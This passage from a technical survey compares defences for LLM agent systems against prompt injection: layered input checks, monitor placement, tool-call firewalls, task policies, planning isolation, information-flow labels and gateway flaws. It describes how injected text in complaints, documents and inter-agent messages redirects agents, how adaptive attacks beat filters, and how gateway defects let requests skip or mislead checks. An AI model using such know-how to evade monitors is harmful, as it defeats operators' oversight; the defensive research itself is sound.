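| TAMAS | Turn a team of agents against its task | 355 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| OmniLeak | Extract data through an orchestrator and its agents | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ASB | Make a single agent run a malicious tool | 1,270 | 44.6 | 15.0 | 38.9 | 13.2 |
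| OverThink | Make a single agent waste effort on a decoy problem | 2,324 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| All six | | 6,615 | 27.1 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 4.8 |

In the bottom row, local checks seem to provide most of the protection and system checks seem to add a little, but the rows above don't support this as a general rule.

On ACIArena, the local layer barely changed the attack success rate. These attacks travel in messages between agents, which none of the three local checks reads, so they most likely bypassed these checks. The system layer more than halved the success rate. In the cases built on MetaGPT, a framework in which agents pass work along a chain, 28.7 percent of attacks succeeded with local checks alone, and none succeeded once the developers added the charters' rules on topics.

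On ASB, the order reverses, with the local layer outperforming the system layer. ASB's attacks reach a single agent through the user's input, tool results or memory, and the local layer cut their success by two thirds. The system layer also inspected what the agent received, so its failures here look more like misclassification. It may also have recognised some attacks without stopping them, because in this test it responded to violations in incoming text with reflection, whereas the local layer blocked hostile inputs and tool results outright. The gap of 24 percentage points therefore combines the effects of where each check was placed and how it responded.

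Adding a second layer of checks helped little where the first was already strong. On ASB, adding system checks to local ones lowered the attack success rate from 15.0 to 13.2 percent, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure. On ACIArena, adding local checks to system ones lowered it by 0.1 points. The best argument in these results for having both layers is that a company whose agents both use tools and talk to each other is exposed to both kinds of attack.

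The developers also tested the system layer's fixed rules and model-judged rules separately. Fixed rules alone lowered overall attack success from 27.1 to 26.4 percent, and model-judged rules alone lowered it to 21.7 percent. Most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, so checks on routes and formats did not catch them. In one TAMAS case, an attacker posing as a director of e-learning expanded a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The message passed the fixed rules and the local checks, but a rule about authority stopped it. Fixed rules did stop some attacks, such as a message in ACIArena that contained a forbidden web address.

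### How one test shapes the average

OverThink supplies 35 percent of the attack cases. Each attack places an unrelated reasoning problem in a document that the agent retrieves, and it succeeds if the model uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens as normal and at least 256 more. The local check on tool results blocked essentially all of these documents.

The system layer had nothing to enforce in this test, because the developers gave the answering agent a charter with no limits on topics or capabilities and installed no check of that charter. Its 34.8 percent is therefore in effect a second measurement of the unguarded agent. *MAS-Guard* attributes all the protection on this test to the local layer.

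The case counts make it possible to recalculate the averages:

| Tests included | No checks | Local only | System only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 27.1 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 4.8 |
| All except OverThink | 23.0 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| The four multi-agent tests | 14.0 | 10.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Whether the local or the system layer ranks higher depends on which tests go into the average. With OverThink included, the local layer prevents 71 percent of the attacks that succeed against unguarded agents, and the system layer prevents 19 percent. Without OverThink, the local layer prevents 48 percent and the system layer 34 percent. On the four multi-agent tests, the system layer does much better than the local one.

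A more basic objection to averaging is that the rates may measure different things. *SoK* examined 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that the 13 that calculated an attack success rate did not all count the same event. It concludes that such rates can be compared or aggregated only if their definitions match. The overall figure in *MAS-Guard* combines the rate at which malicious tools run, the average severity of data exposure and the share of answers that take too long. The paper warns against reading this figure as a measure of real-world harm.

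OverThink can also distort the average in the other direction. Its attacks never succeeded when the agent's model was Grok-4.3, even without checks. Overall attack success for that model reportedly fell from 30.9 to 8.8 percent, but excluding OverThink, it fell from 47.7 to 13.6 percent. The overall figures understate how exposed these agents were to the other attacks. The developers published separate results for each layer only for GPT-5.6-Terra, so it is uncertain whether the split between the layers holds for other models.

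### Other differences between the layers

The two layers also differed in how closely their rules fitted the tests. The developers tuned the local layer's prompts on five other datasets. An AI model wrote the system layer's charters for each test, using the test's documentation and sample cases separate from the scored ones. On AgentLeak, a program also filled in the permitted and forbidden data fields for each case. The system layer's results on these tests therefore show what well-fitted policies can achieve. A company would have to write policies of similar quality for its own agents and keep them up to date.

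All the attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to the defence. The developers also assume that the orchestration layer is trusted and that the system can observe and intercept what passes through it. If two agents exchange text outside the orchestration layer, through a shared file or a direct connection, the system layer doesn't receive it.

This assumption matters most for agents from outside suppliers, which only the system layer can check. The system layer may miss hidden tool calls inside such an agent. The "system only" results are the closest guide to how well these agents can be protected, but they probably overstate protection against attacks through tools, because in ASB the system layer could inspect the traffic between the agent and its tools.

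Turning on both layers lowered the average score on harmless tasks only slightly. The score fell by 1.6 percentage points with GPT-5.6-Terra, to 48.4 percent, and by about half a point with each of the other two models, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Grok-4.3. Other defences lowered it more. FIDES, which keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context, held attack success on ACIArena to 1.2 percent, but its score on harmless tasks was 43.3 percent with GPT-5.6-Terra.

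The developers did not publish task scores for the separate layers, so we can't tell from their results which placement interferes more with normal work. They also scored only tasks that were not under attack. In one ASB case, the local layer blocked a request to summarise recent research because someone had added a hostile instruction to it. This counted as a security success, but the user got no summary. In a harmless AgentLeak case, the system layer blocked a document request limited to permitted fields.

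### Moving one detector between channels

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner experiment on position because it used the same detector throughout and changed only which connections between agents the detector monitored. Monitoring every message takes time and produces false alarms, so the aim was to find which connections to protect first.

The method ranks the connections without using any data on attacks. If the operator can monitor a share b of a system's |E| connections, the method places the detector on the b × |E| highest-ranked ones, rounded up. With 20 connections and b = 20 percent, the detector monitors four.

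The ranking combines eight measurements. Six come from the graph of which agents may send messages to which others. A connection ranks higher if many of the shortest routes between agents run through it, or if messages have no short detour around it. It ranks lower if the agents at its ends have many other connections, because those agents can compare what they receive. The other two measurements come from trial runs on harmless tasks. The researchers remove the connection, or replace its messages with empty filler, and measure how much the system's accuracy falls.

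On average, the most consequential 20 percent of connections accounted for more than half of successful attacks. When the detector monitored 20 percent of connections, it prevented 32.2 percent of attacks if those connections were chosen by ranking and 14.0 percent if they were chosen at random. The detector and the number of monitored connections were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from where the detector was placed.

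The ranked placement protected better than the random one but scored lower on harmless tasks, at 93.3 percent compared with 97.4 percent. A likely reason is that a connection matters to an attacker when other agents depend on it, so a false alarm there also does more damage.

Even the ranked placement failed to prevent about two thirds of the attacks. Some of these presumably entered on connections that the detector didn't monitor, and it may have misclassified others. The prevention rate corresponds to cr in the formula 1 − cr, so on its own it doesn't show whether monitoring more connections or improving the detector would help more.

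Unlike the complaint in the support assistant, the attacks in this study corrupted messages between agents. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system gave a wrong answer on a task it normally got right. Their results therefore concern text already inside the system, and they don't compare checks on messages with checks on tool results. The ranking held against attackers who tried to work out which connections mattered or where the defences were.

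Such a ranking would be of little use for the support assistant. The orchestrator exchanges messages with two agents, and neither agent has another route to the orchestrator. There are only four connections, two in each direction, so the company can check them all.

### Filters on either side of a tool

Where a check is placed also matters within a single tool call. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put one filter on the arguments an agent sends to a tool and another on the results that come back. Both filters are language models that receive the user's original task. The argument filter removes data the tool does not need. The result filter rewrites the tool's output to leave out suspected instructions.

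They tested the filters with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 949 attack cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work. The figures are percentages:

| Filter | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 83.0 | 50.0 |
| On arguments | 18.2 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| On results | 0.0 | 74.1 | 69.2 |
| On both | 0.0 | 58.4 | 58.6 |

The result filter was better on every measure. It acts before the model reads the hostile text, so the agent can carry on with the user's task. By the time the argument filter acts, the model may already be following the attacker's instructions. The argument filter can remove private data from the call, but it can do little about an injected instruction whose arguments look necessary. Using both filters added no security in this test, and the agent completed fewer tasks than with the result filter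 alone.

The argument filter also introduced errors. In one case, an agent tried to look up the prices of four hotels. The filter reasoned that it should pass on only highly rated hotels, and replaced the four names with four famous hotels the agent had not asked about. A check that can only allow or block a call can't replace its arguments in this way.

*LivePI* (2026) uses the same reasoning about timing to combine an early and a late check. The early check screens the prompt before the model reads it, but only produces warnings. When the agent proposes a tool call, a fixed policy allows it, sends it for review or blocks it, based on the earlier warnings, the call's arguments and whether the session has already taken in untrusted content. In the support assistant, a mildly suspicious complaint could still reach the database agent, but the email that followed would get a stricter review.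 This works only if the two checks share a record of the session.

The zero in the table depends on weak attacks. Filters and classifiers have done far worse against attackers who adapt. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate from 0 to 30 percent against the result filter, and from 8 to 75.5 percent against PromptArmor, which detects and removes suspected injections. The filters still checked the hostile text in these runs, so the failures were misclassifications. Neither *MAS-Guard* layer has been tested in a comparable way.

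Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found a flaw in ASB that matters for comparing layers. ASB adds the attacker's tool to the tools the agent has chosen, even when the agent did not select it. It then counts any use of that tool as a successful attack, so some of the successes result from the test's own design. When the researchers let an unprotected GPT-4o agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6 to 9.3 percent. They recommend against using ASB's figures in future evaluations.

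*MAS-Guard* does not mention correcting the flaw in its description of the ASB runs. If the flaw remained, the 15.0 and 38.9 percent figures partly reflect how well each layer blocks a malicious tool that the test itself selected. The local layer might still be better, but the size of its lead would be a less reliable measure of how much better it detects hostile text.

### Permitted paths between agents

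Another approach fixes the order in which agents may call one another. ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, adapts control-flow integrity, a software security technique that prevents a program from jumping to a step its design doesn't allow. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how ControlValve works.

Before the agents start, a language model draws up a graph of the calls the task may involve and writes a plain-language rule for each permitted step. During the run, ordinary code checks that each action follows the graph, and then a second model judges whether the action's content and context satisfy the rule for that step. The first model works only from trusted information, so a malicious web page or customer record can't influence the graph or the rules.

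For the employee's request in the support assistant, the graph would allow the orchestrator to call the database agent and then the email agent. The hostile complaint uses the same calls in the same order but changes who receives the summary, so the check against the graph would let it through. Stopping the leak would then depend on the rule for the last step. The rule "send the summary only to the head of support" would stop it, but "send the summary to the relevant people" might not.

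*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* identifies ControlValve's main weakness as the risk that the planning model may write rules that are too loose, leaving a gap for the whole task. The small effect of fixed rules in *MAS-Guard* is consistent with this, because attacks that stay on permitted routes are common in current tests. A graph of permitted calls is more useful when an attack needs an unusual step, such as a direct call from the database agent to the email agent.

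### The time that checks add

*MAS-Guard* gives the computing cost of the experiments but not the delay that a user would notice. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did measure running times. These are the totals, in seconds, for AgentDojo's tasks without attacks:

| Filter | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 511 | 1,280 |
| On arguments | 1,257 | 1,421 |
| On results | 1,697 | 2,195 |
| On both | 2,384 | 2,629 |

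The result filter more than tripled the running time with GPT-4o and increased it by about 70 percent with Qwen3-32B. Much of the delay probably arises because the filter writes out a new version of every tool result. The average number of tokens generated per task rose from 303 to 1,675. A classifier that returned a single verdict would generate far fewer tokens, but it could not remove a hostile sentence and keep the rest of the result.

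A filter needs the same computing time inside an agent as at a gateway, but its placement affects which agents have to wait. If each agent has its own copy, a slow check delays only that agent, but the company pays for capacity that may often be idle. A shared service uses its capacity better but puts all the agents in one queue. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that an overloaded guard service delays every agent behind it. In one test, throughput fell by 23.3 percent and the other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds.

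Moving checks into the agents doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. The local checks in *MAS-Guard* run inside each agent but all use the same small model, so they can still share one queue if the company runs a single copy of it. In the experiments, the system layer failed open after 45 seconds per event, so a long enough queue would also reduce its coverage. Giving each agent separate capacity, or limiting how much of the shared service one agent can use, would keep a delay in one agent's checks from spreading to the others.

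## Experiments that check actions and data flow instead of inputs

Adaptive attackers have beaten filters that stopped every attack in a fixed test, and moving such a filter elsewhere in the system does not make it harder to fool. Some researchers conclude that no arrangement of input checks is enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, recommends designing agents so that once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects.

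Developers can check actions and data flow with rules that decide on each tool call, with plans that the agent makes before it reads anything untrusted, or with labels that stay attached to data until it leaves the system. In all three, the hostile complaint in the support assistant still reaches a model, but the aim is to stop the copy of the summary from reaching the outside address.

### Fixed rules on every tool call

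Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, present a firewall for tool calls. A library patches the software through which the agent calls its model. When the model proposes a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the call to a gateway, which takes three steps:

1. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and flags the call as suspicious if it has to stop early.
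2. It compares the text with 22 patterns of known attacks, such as a destructive database command hidden in a query.
3. It applies the company's own rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person decides.

AEGIS inspects the email agent's call, not the complaint. The call sends an ordinary summary to two addresses. One of the patterns looks for personal data, including email addresses, but every legitimate email contains an address too, so the company would have to write a rule about recipients to stop the leak.

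AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that its developers compiled from known techniques. Its detection patterns target much the same techniques, so the result is weak evidence that AEGIS would block new attacks. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

AEGIS also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. An agent makes many calls per task, so the share of tasks affected is much higher. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless task of 20 calls is

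1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰ ≈ 0.21

A block or a wait for approval would interrupt about 21 percent of such tasks. Because this estimate is based on only six false alarms, the true rate per call could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.6 percent, which would mean interruptions in 8 to 41 percent of tasks.

The false alarms are also probably not independent, because all six came from database queries with OR conditions. If only one task in ten used such queries, at most 10 percent of tasks would be interrupted, but each of those would have 2.4 false alarms on average. The support assistant could easily be affected, since searching for complaints about either of two products requires an OR condition. Yuan and colleagues suggest making an exception for the affected tool.

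### A policy for each task

A general rule about recipients has to allow every address that any employee might legitimately use. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, avoid this by deriving a separate policy from each task. In the support assistant, it would work like this:

1. The employee asks for a summary of the week's complaints, to be sent to the head of support. Before any tool runs, a language model turns the request into rules that allow the assistant to read this week's records and send mail to that one address. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
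2. The hostile record arrives. The model may now propose a new policy, because tool results can contain information that the task needs.
3. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies. If the new one allows only calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.
4. The email agent proposes to write to both addresses. Progent blocks the call and tells the agent why, so that it can try again with the right recipient.

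*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* raises the concern that hostile tool results could loosen a policy when Progent updates it. Progent accepts a new policy automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. Any expansion needs approval, so a hostile tool result that misleads the policy-writing model still gains no new permissions unless the approver accepts the expansion.

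Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o and approved every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The ASB result is harder to interpret because of the flaw that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in that test. When people reviewed the initial policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewers had few to check.

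The main tests approved everything, so they measured how well the model writes policies and did not use the formal guarantee. They also provide little evidence about current models. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left AgentDojo out of its experiments partly because frontier models now resist the benchmark's standard attacks without any defence. Progent's guarantee is a better argument for it than these test results, because the guarantee does not depend on how cleverly an attacker words the text.

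That guarantee assumes that the task comes from an honest user, so it matters where the policy layer sits. In a test with a coordinator and six other agents, Shi and colleagues put one policy layer around the whole system, but they also describe giving each agent its own. If the company used separate layers, the email agent's "task" would be the orchestrator's instruction, which may already contain the attacker's address. Progent would then write a policy that allows email to that address.

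### Planning before reading

Another way to protect the plan is to finish it before any untrusted text arrives. *Design Patterns* describes six patterns for this kind of isolation. In the strictest, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. In a looser one, a separate model reads each document and returns only a yes or no, so a hostile document can affect only the answer about itself. The paper supports these patterns with ten case studies but no measurements.

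CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, is the most general version. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text. For the employee's request, the program might be:

```
records = read_complaints(this_week)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these complaints", records)
send_email(head_of_support, summary)
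```

The program fixes the recipient before anyone opens the record. The hostile sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which may write a misleading summary but can't send it anywhere. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value came from and checks policies before each tool call (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*).

The support assistant would also need to separate instructions from data in the orchestrator's message to the email agent. If the email agent has its own planner and receives the message as a single text, it can treat the summary as part of the instruction. Zhou and Zhang mention a multi-agent version of CaMeL that sends trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels.

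CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot change the plan. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), this guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that plans are written in a subset of Python, where features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow. Kolluri and colleagues, citing CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES together, say such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

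Tool descriptions are a weak point if the planner reads them. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, demonstrated this on an earlier system, IsolateGPT. A taxi app's description told the planner to leave out a competing app, and the planner obeyed. ACE therefore plans in stages:

1. A model that has only the user's request invents the tools it would like to have, such as a "complaint reader" and an "email sender", and writes a plan with them.
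2. Another model matches each imagined tool with the installed ones. It judges every pair separately, so one tool's description can't disqualify another tool.
3. Ordinary code analyses the finished plan and rejects it if private data could reach a tool without clearance for it.
4. Each tool runs in its own container and receives only the data that the plan gives it.

In 1,054 attack cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, ACE never ran the attacker's tool. It ran the expected tool in 60 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the models, but the test did not measure whether the answers were correct. On a set of tool-use tasks, accuracy ranged from 67 to 100 percent. The main results don't include an unprotected agent on the same tasks, so they don't show how much of the shortfall ACE causes. Li, Mallick and colleagues also say they cannot formally guarantee the privacy analysis, for much the same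 reason as with CaMeL's Python.

### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes but attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. *SPA* (2026) traces the integrity label to the Biba model and the confidentiality label to the Bell–LaPadula model, both classic models of computer security.

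When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one record and Ben, Chloe and Dev another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary code can apply two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if it made the decision from trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

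Applied simply, the first rule would block the email that the employee asked for, because everything in the database agent's context would count as untrusted once the agent had read an outsider's complaint. FIDES therefore stores the record in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a quarantined model for summarising, then pass the summary to the mail tool. The decision to send and the choice of recipient remain trusted, although the body of the email is untrusted.

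When one agent rewords a record for another, a gateway can no longer tell where the data came from. Labels restore this information because they depend on the data's source, which rewording doesn't change. The harness must still carry each label from one agent to the next, because the label is lost at the first message if the agents exchange plain text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack:

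| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and rules, no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

There were 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent. AgentDojo recorded three against FIDES with its rules switched on, but Costa and colleagues reclassified all three after inspecting them. They made such corrections when, for example, an attack only altered text or the policy allowed the message.

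The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of the fields in its own data that attacks would use. The result is therefore good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often developers get them right.

### Unlabelled channels

If a label is lost, untrusted data can get past the checks, just as it can through an overlooked path around a gateway. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the orchestrator saves a note about the complaint on Monday and loads it on Tuesday, the note no longer has its label, and the harness may treat it as trusted. *MemLineage* stores the label with the note and signs both, so any later change to the label invalidates the signature.

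Kravchenko and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in their own configuration of FIDES, which did not check the path from memory to the answer the user receives. When the prompts encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded. Kravchenko works for a vendor in this field and the team wrote the FIDES policies itself, so this is a finding about one configuration. It still shows that many attacks can succeed through a single unchecked path, even when the design's other rules work.

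Their own system, APPA, marks data from an unlabelled tool as "unknown". The agent may use this data freely, but before a sensitive action, a registered procedure must assign a proper label or APPA blocks the action. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. However, APPA completed only 71 of 150 memory tasks under normal prompts, while the FIDES configuration with the unchecked path completed all 150.

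*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label explosion, in which data mixes until everything carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. A model makes this worse because it processes its whole context together, so a cautious system has to assume that every source in it influenced the output. The paper suggests labels that estimate how much of a source remains in the output, and signatures that would justify trusting some sources, such as a software maker's own documentation.

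### Lost flexibility and the work of writing policies

The loss on banking tasks is large because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and an injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in text it reads. A system that ignores the meaning of the text can't distinguish the two, so it blocks both or asks a person.

Kolluri and colleagues, mostly the same Microsoft researchers who built FIDES, reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Real agents without such protection often ask for approval before every consequential action, while benchmarks let them act without asking. The researchers therefore counted the tasks each agent completed without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, FIDES completed 50.1 percent of tasks this way and its successor, Prudentia, completed 59.1 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for an agent that had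 to ask before every consequential action.

Prudentia gives the planner the labels and rules so that the planner can choose steps that won't be blocked. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But an endorsement given by mistake would also allow all ten jobs. The experiment involved no users and assumed that people would stop any harmful call.

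The objection about effort is harder to answer. Progent generates its policies automatically, and Costa and colleagues needed only a few variants of their two rules for the whole benchmark. But somebody still has to label each data source and describe what each tool does. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, as Zhou and Zhang note can happen, the old policy would still allow the call.

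### Harm through permitted actions

By default, none of these designs stops a hostile record from distorting a summary that goes to the right person, for example with an instruction to leave out a dangerous fault. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions and attacks that only affect the agent's text answers. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter rule could require the body of the email to be trusted too. Under that rule, the assistant could never email a summary of what customers had written.

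Short answers from a quarantined model carry a similar risk. FIDES can let a yes or no from untrusted data influence the plan, on the grounds that one bit is too small to contain an instruction. Zhou and Zhang object that one bit can still decide something the source has no authority to decide. If the assistant asks whether a complaint qualifies for a refund, a customer can word the complaint to get a yes. Even with a safe answer format, the refund needs approval from someone entitled to give it.

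An agent's choice of actions can leak information. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or summarises, but it does not stop an observer from inferring information from which tools the agent calls, because a rule against this would block too much useful work. ACE's analysis does follow how data affects the choice of tools through the branches of a plan, which is easier when the whole plan exists in advance.

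### Actions need complete mediation too

An agent can bypass a rule on email recipients if it can send mail by a route the rule doesn't check. AEGIS does not cover calls made outside the software it patches. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but it then misses the agent's built-in tools. Toyoda and colleagues found that subprocesses and background jobs can also escape checks on tool calls.

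A restriction can also disappear between two components that both work correctly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a policy allows one summary to go to one person, but the system turns this policy into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail server verifies the credential and delivers the message to anyone. To prevent this, the credentials and checks must allow only effects that the policy allows.

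Limits on quantity need shared records. If an agent is allowed one purchase and permits two helpers to make one each, the system can make two purchases even though each helper obeys its own limit.

Complete mediation is still easier to achieve for actions than for inputs, because a company decides which tools and credentials its assistant has but can't control what strangers write in a complaint form. For example, if the assistant can't send mail outside the company, it doesn't need a perfect rule about outside recipients.

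### Which input checks remain necessary

If the company only wants to prevent unauthorised actions, a well-built version of these designs removes the need for a classifier on customer records, incoming mail and help articles. Other channels still need a check, or a change to the system that replaces it:

| Input channel | Is an input check still needed to prevent unauthorised actions? |
|---|---|
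| 1. User message | Yes, if users may be hostile or paste in outside text, because these designs generally trust the user's request |
| 2. Retrieved document | No, if the system treats it as untrusted |
| 3. Remote tool result | No, if the system treats it as untrusted |
| 4. Local tool result | No, if the system treats it as untrusted |
| 5. Tool description | Yes with FIDES, which trusts descriptions; less so with ACE, which plans without them |
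| 6. Stored memory | Yes, unless labels stay with the notes between sessions |
| 7. Message from another agent | Yes, unless instructions and untrusted data travel separately |

A classifier on the first four channels can still protect the accuracy of what the assistant writes. It may be the only automatic protection against the distorted summary, and it would have to check the complaint before the quarantined model reads it.

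## Defects and drift recorded in gateways and policies

A classifier that checks a customer's complaint protects the summary only if it reads the same text the model receives. Security advisories and release notes record many cases in which a gateway ran a check and then forwarded something the check had not read. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, looked for such mismatches in agentgateway, an open-source gateway, and named three properties it must preserve: each argument stays in its intended field, a policy can detect whether it has read the whole request, and a session stays with the server it was opened for. Agentgateway had violated all three at some point, and its developers have since fixed these defects.

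### Arguments that end up in other fields

Many company services have an ordinary HTTP interface, described in a format called OpenAPI, and do not use MCP. Agentgateway can translate between the two by putting the arguments of a tool call into the path, query string and headers of an HTTP request. If the support assistant's customer database were such a service, the customer number in the database agent's call would become part of a web address.

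Before version 0.12.0, agentgateway inserted argument values from tool calls into requests without cleaning them, so one value could add extra parameters or headers. If the argument was a customer number, for example, a check on the tool call would have read a single odd-looking number, while the database received a request with extra fields. The agent's model writes the arguments, so hostile text that influences the model could influence them too.

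The fix encodes special characters in path and query values, accepts only headers declared in the service's description, and stops arguments from replacing existing headers. GCVE's *GHSA-v2x6-wwfw-r2rq* (2026) credits the researcher spacewander with reporting the flaw and lists only users of the translation feature as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 4.9 out of 10.

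According to Guan, spacewander found related faults in three other gateways: Higress, LiteLLM and Unla. The four projects use different programming languages and HTTP software, so the translation step is a more likely cause than any one library. Later steps cannot correct the error, because the HTTP software that sends the request cannot determine where one field was supposed to end.

A gateway can also change a message that it does not translate. JSON-RPC, the message format MCP uses, treats field names that differ only in capitalization as different names. Before version 0.6.0, Envoy AI Gateway treated them as the same. If a message contained both the standard name and a variant, the gateway could choose the variant and write a clean new message from it. A check in front of the gateway could then approve one tool while the server ran another. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) rates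 the fault as low severity, at 3.7. It still matters to companies that put several gateways in a row, because each gateway parses the message again and may interpret it differently.

GitLab traces the fault partly to MCP's own Go software development kit. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-27896*, version 1.3.1 of the kit corrected how it handled capital letters. But the fix introduced a new parser, and Docker's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* describes how that parser accepted some field names with an extra invisible character as if they were the standard ones. A proxy that looked for exact names could again miss a message that the server would accept. A gateway avoids faults of this kind if it refuses ambiguous messages and forwards exactly the version it checked.

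### Requests that a policy reads only in part

Gateways limit how much of a request they hold in memory, since an endless request could exhaust the memory. Agentgateway lets operators write rules in Common Expression Language (CEL) that can search the body of a request for a forbidden phrase. Before version 1.4.0, if the body exceeded the limit, the gateway gave the rule only the first part, without any sign that the rest was missing, and then forwarded the whole body. Guan confirmed that a rule that blocked a short request containing a forbidden phrase let through a long one with the same phrase beyond the limit.

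This can happen without an attacker. Agents resend their conversation with every request, so a long session can outgrow the limit, and a check that earlier read the whole conversation may then read only part of it.

Since 1.4.0, a rule that uses the full body fails to evaluate unless all of the body fits. A separate variable contains the beginning of the body, which is enough to recognise a file type but not to show that a phrase is absent.

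With this repair, operators who upgrade without rewriting their old deny rules lose some protection on large requests. Before the upgrade, a deny rule would still find a phrase near the start of an oversized request. After it, the same rule fails to evaluate, and as Guan points out, a deny rule that fails to evaluate does not block anything. For tool traffic, version 1.6 closes the gap more simply, by refusing MCP requests that exceed the limit (agentgateway).

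A similar gap remains on the response side. If an event in a streamed response is larger than the limit (32 MiB by default), the gateway forwards it unchecked and resumes checking with the next event. The agentgateway documentation describes this behavior, and few text responses will contain an event that large.

### Sessions that keep their connection but change their policy

In older versions of MCP, a client opens a session with a server and includes the session's identifier in later requests. Agentgateway saved the server connection with the session. Before version 1.4.0, it applied the authorisation policy from the current request's route but used the connection from the saved session, without checking that the two matched.

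If the company had a strict policy for its customer database and a loose one for a server with public help articles, a call to the database could have been checked against the loose policy. The fault affected installations that used sessions and had several backends on different routes. The advisory, GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq, has a high severity score of 8.1.

The gateway now records which backend each session belongs to and refuses to resume the session if a request selects a different one. Guan notes that the developers also added a test for this case. Before the fix, every call already went through a policy decision, so counting unchecked calls would not have revealed the fault. In Toyoda and colleagues' terms, these actions were "checked", even though the check used the wrong policy.

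A gateway must also ensure that only the user who opened a session can resume it. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package* (2026) describes a proxy that wrote the caller's identity into the session identifier to prevent hijacking, but never checked it against the identity of whoever resumed the session. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* reports a similar omission in MCP's Python SDK, which looked up sessions by identifier alone. The repair in agentgateway ties the session to a backend and would not by itself detect that a different user had resumed it.

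Two advisories from May 2026 concern paths inside a gateway that skipped a check. In Kuadrant's MCP Gateway, requests on an internal route for opening sessions skipped the session validator and were protected only by a single shared value (GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp*, 2026). In Obot, any logged-in user who had a server's identifier could use that server, regardless of the access rules (GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp*, 2026). All the traffic crossed the gateway in both cases, so the graph test for complete mediation would miss these bypasses if it deleted the whole gateway from the graph. The test has to delete the node for the check inside the gateway instead.

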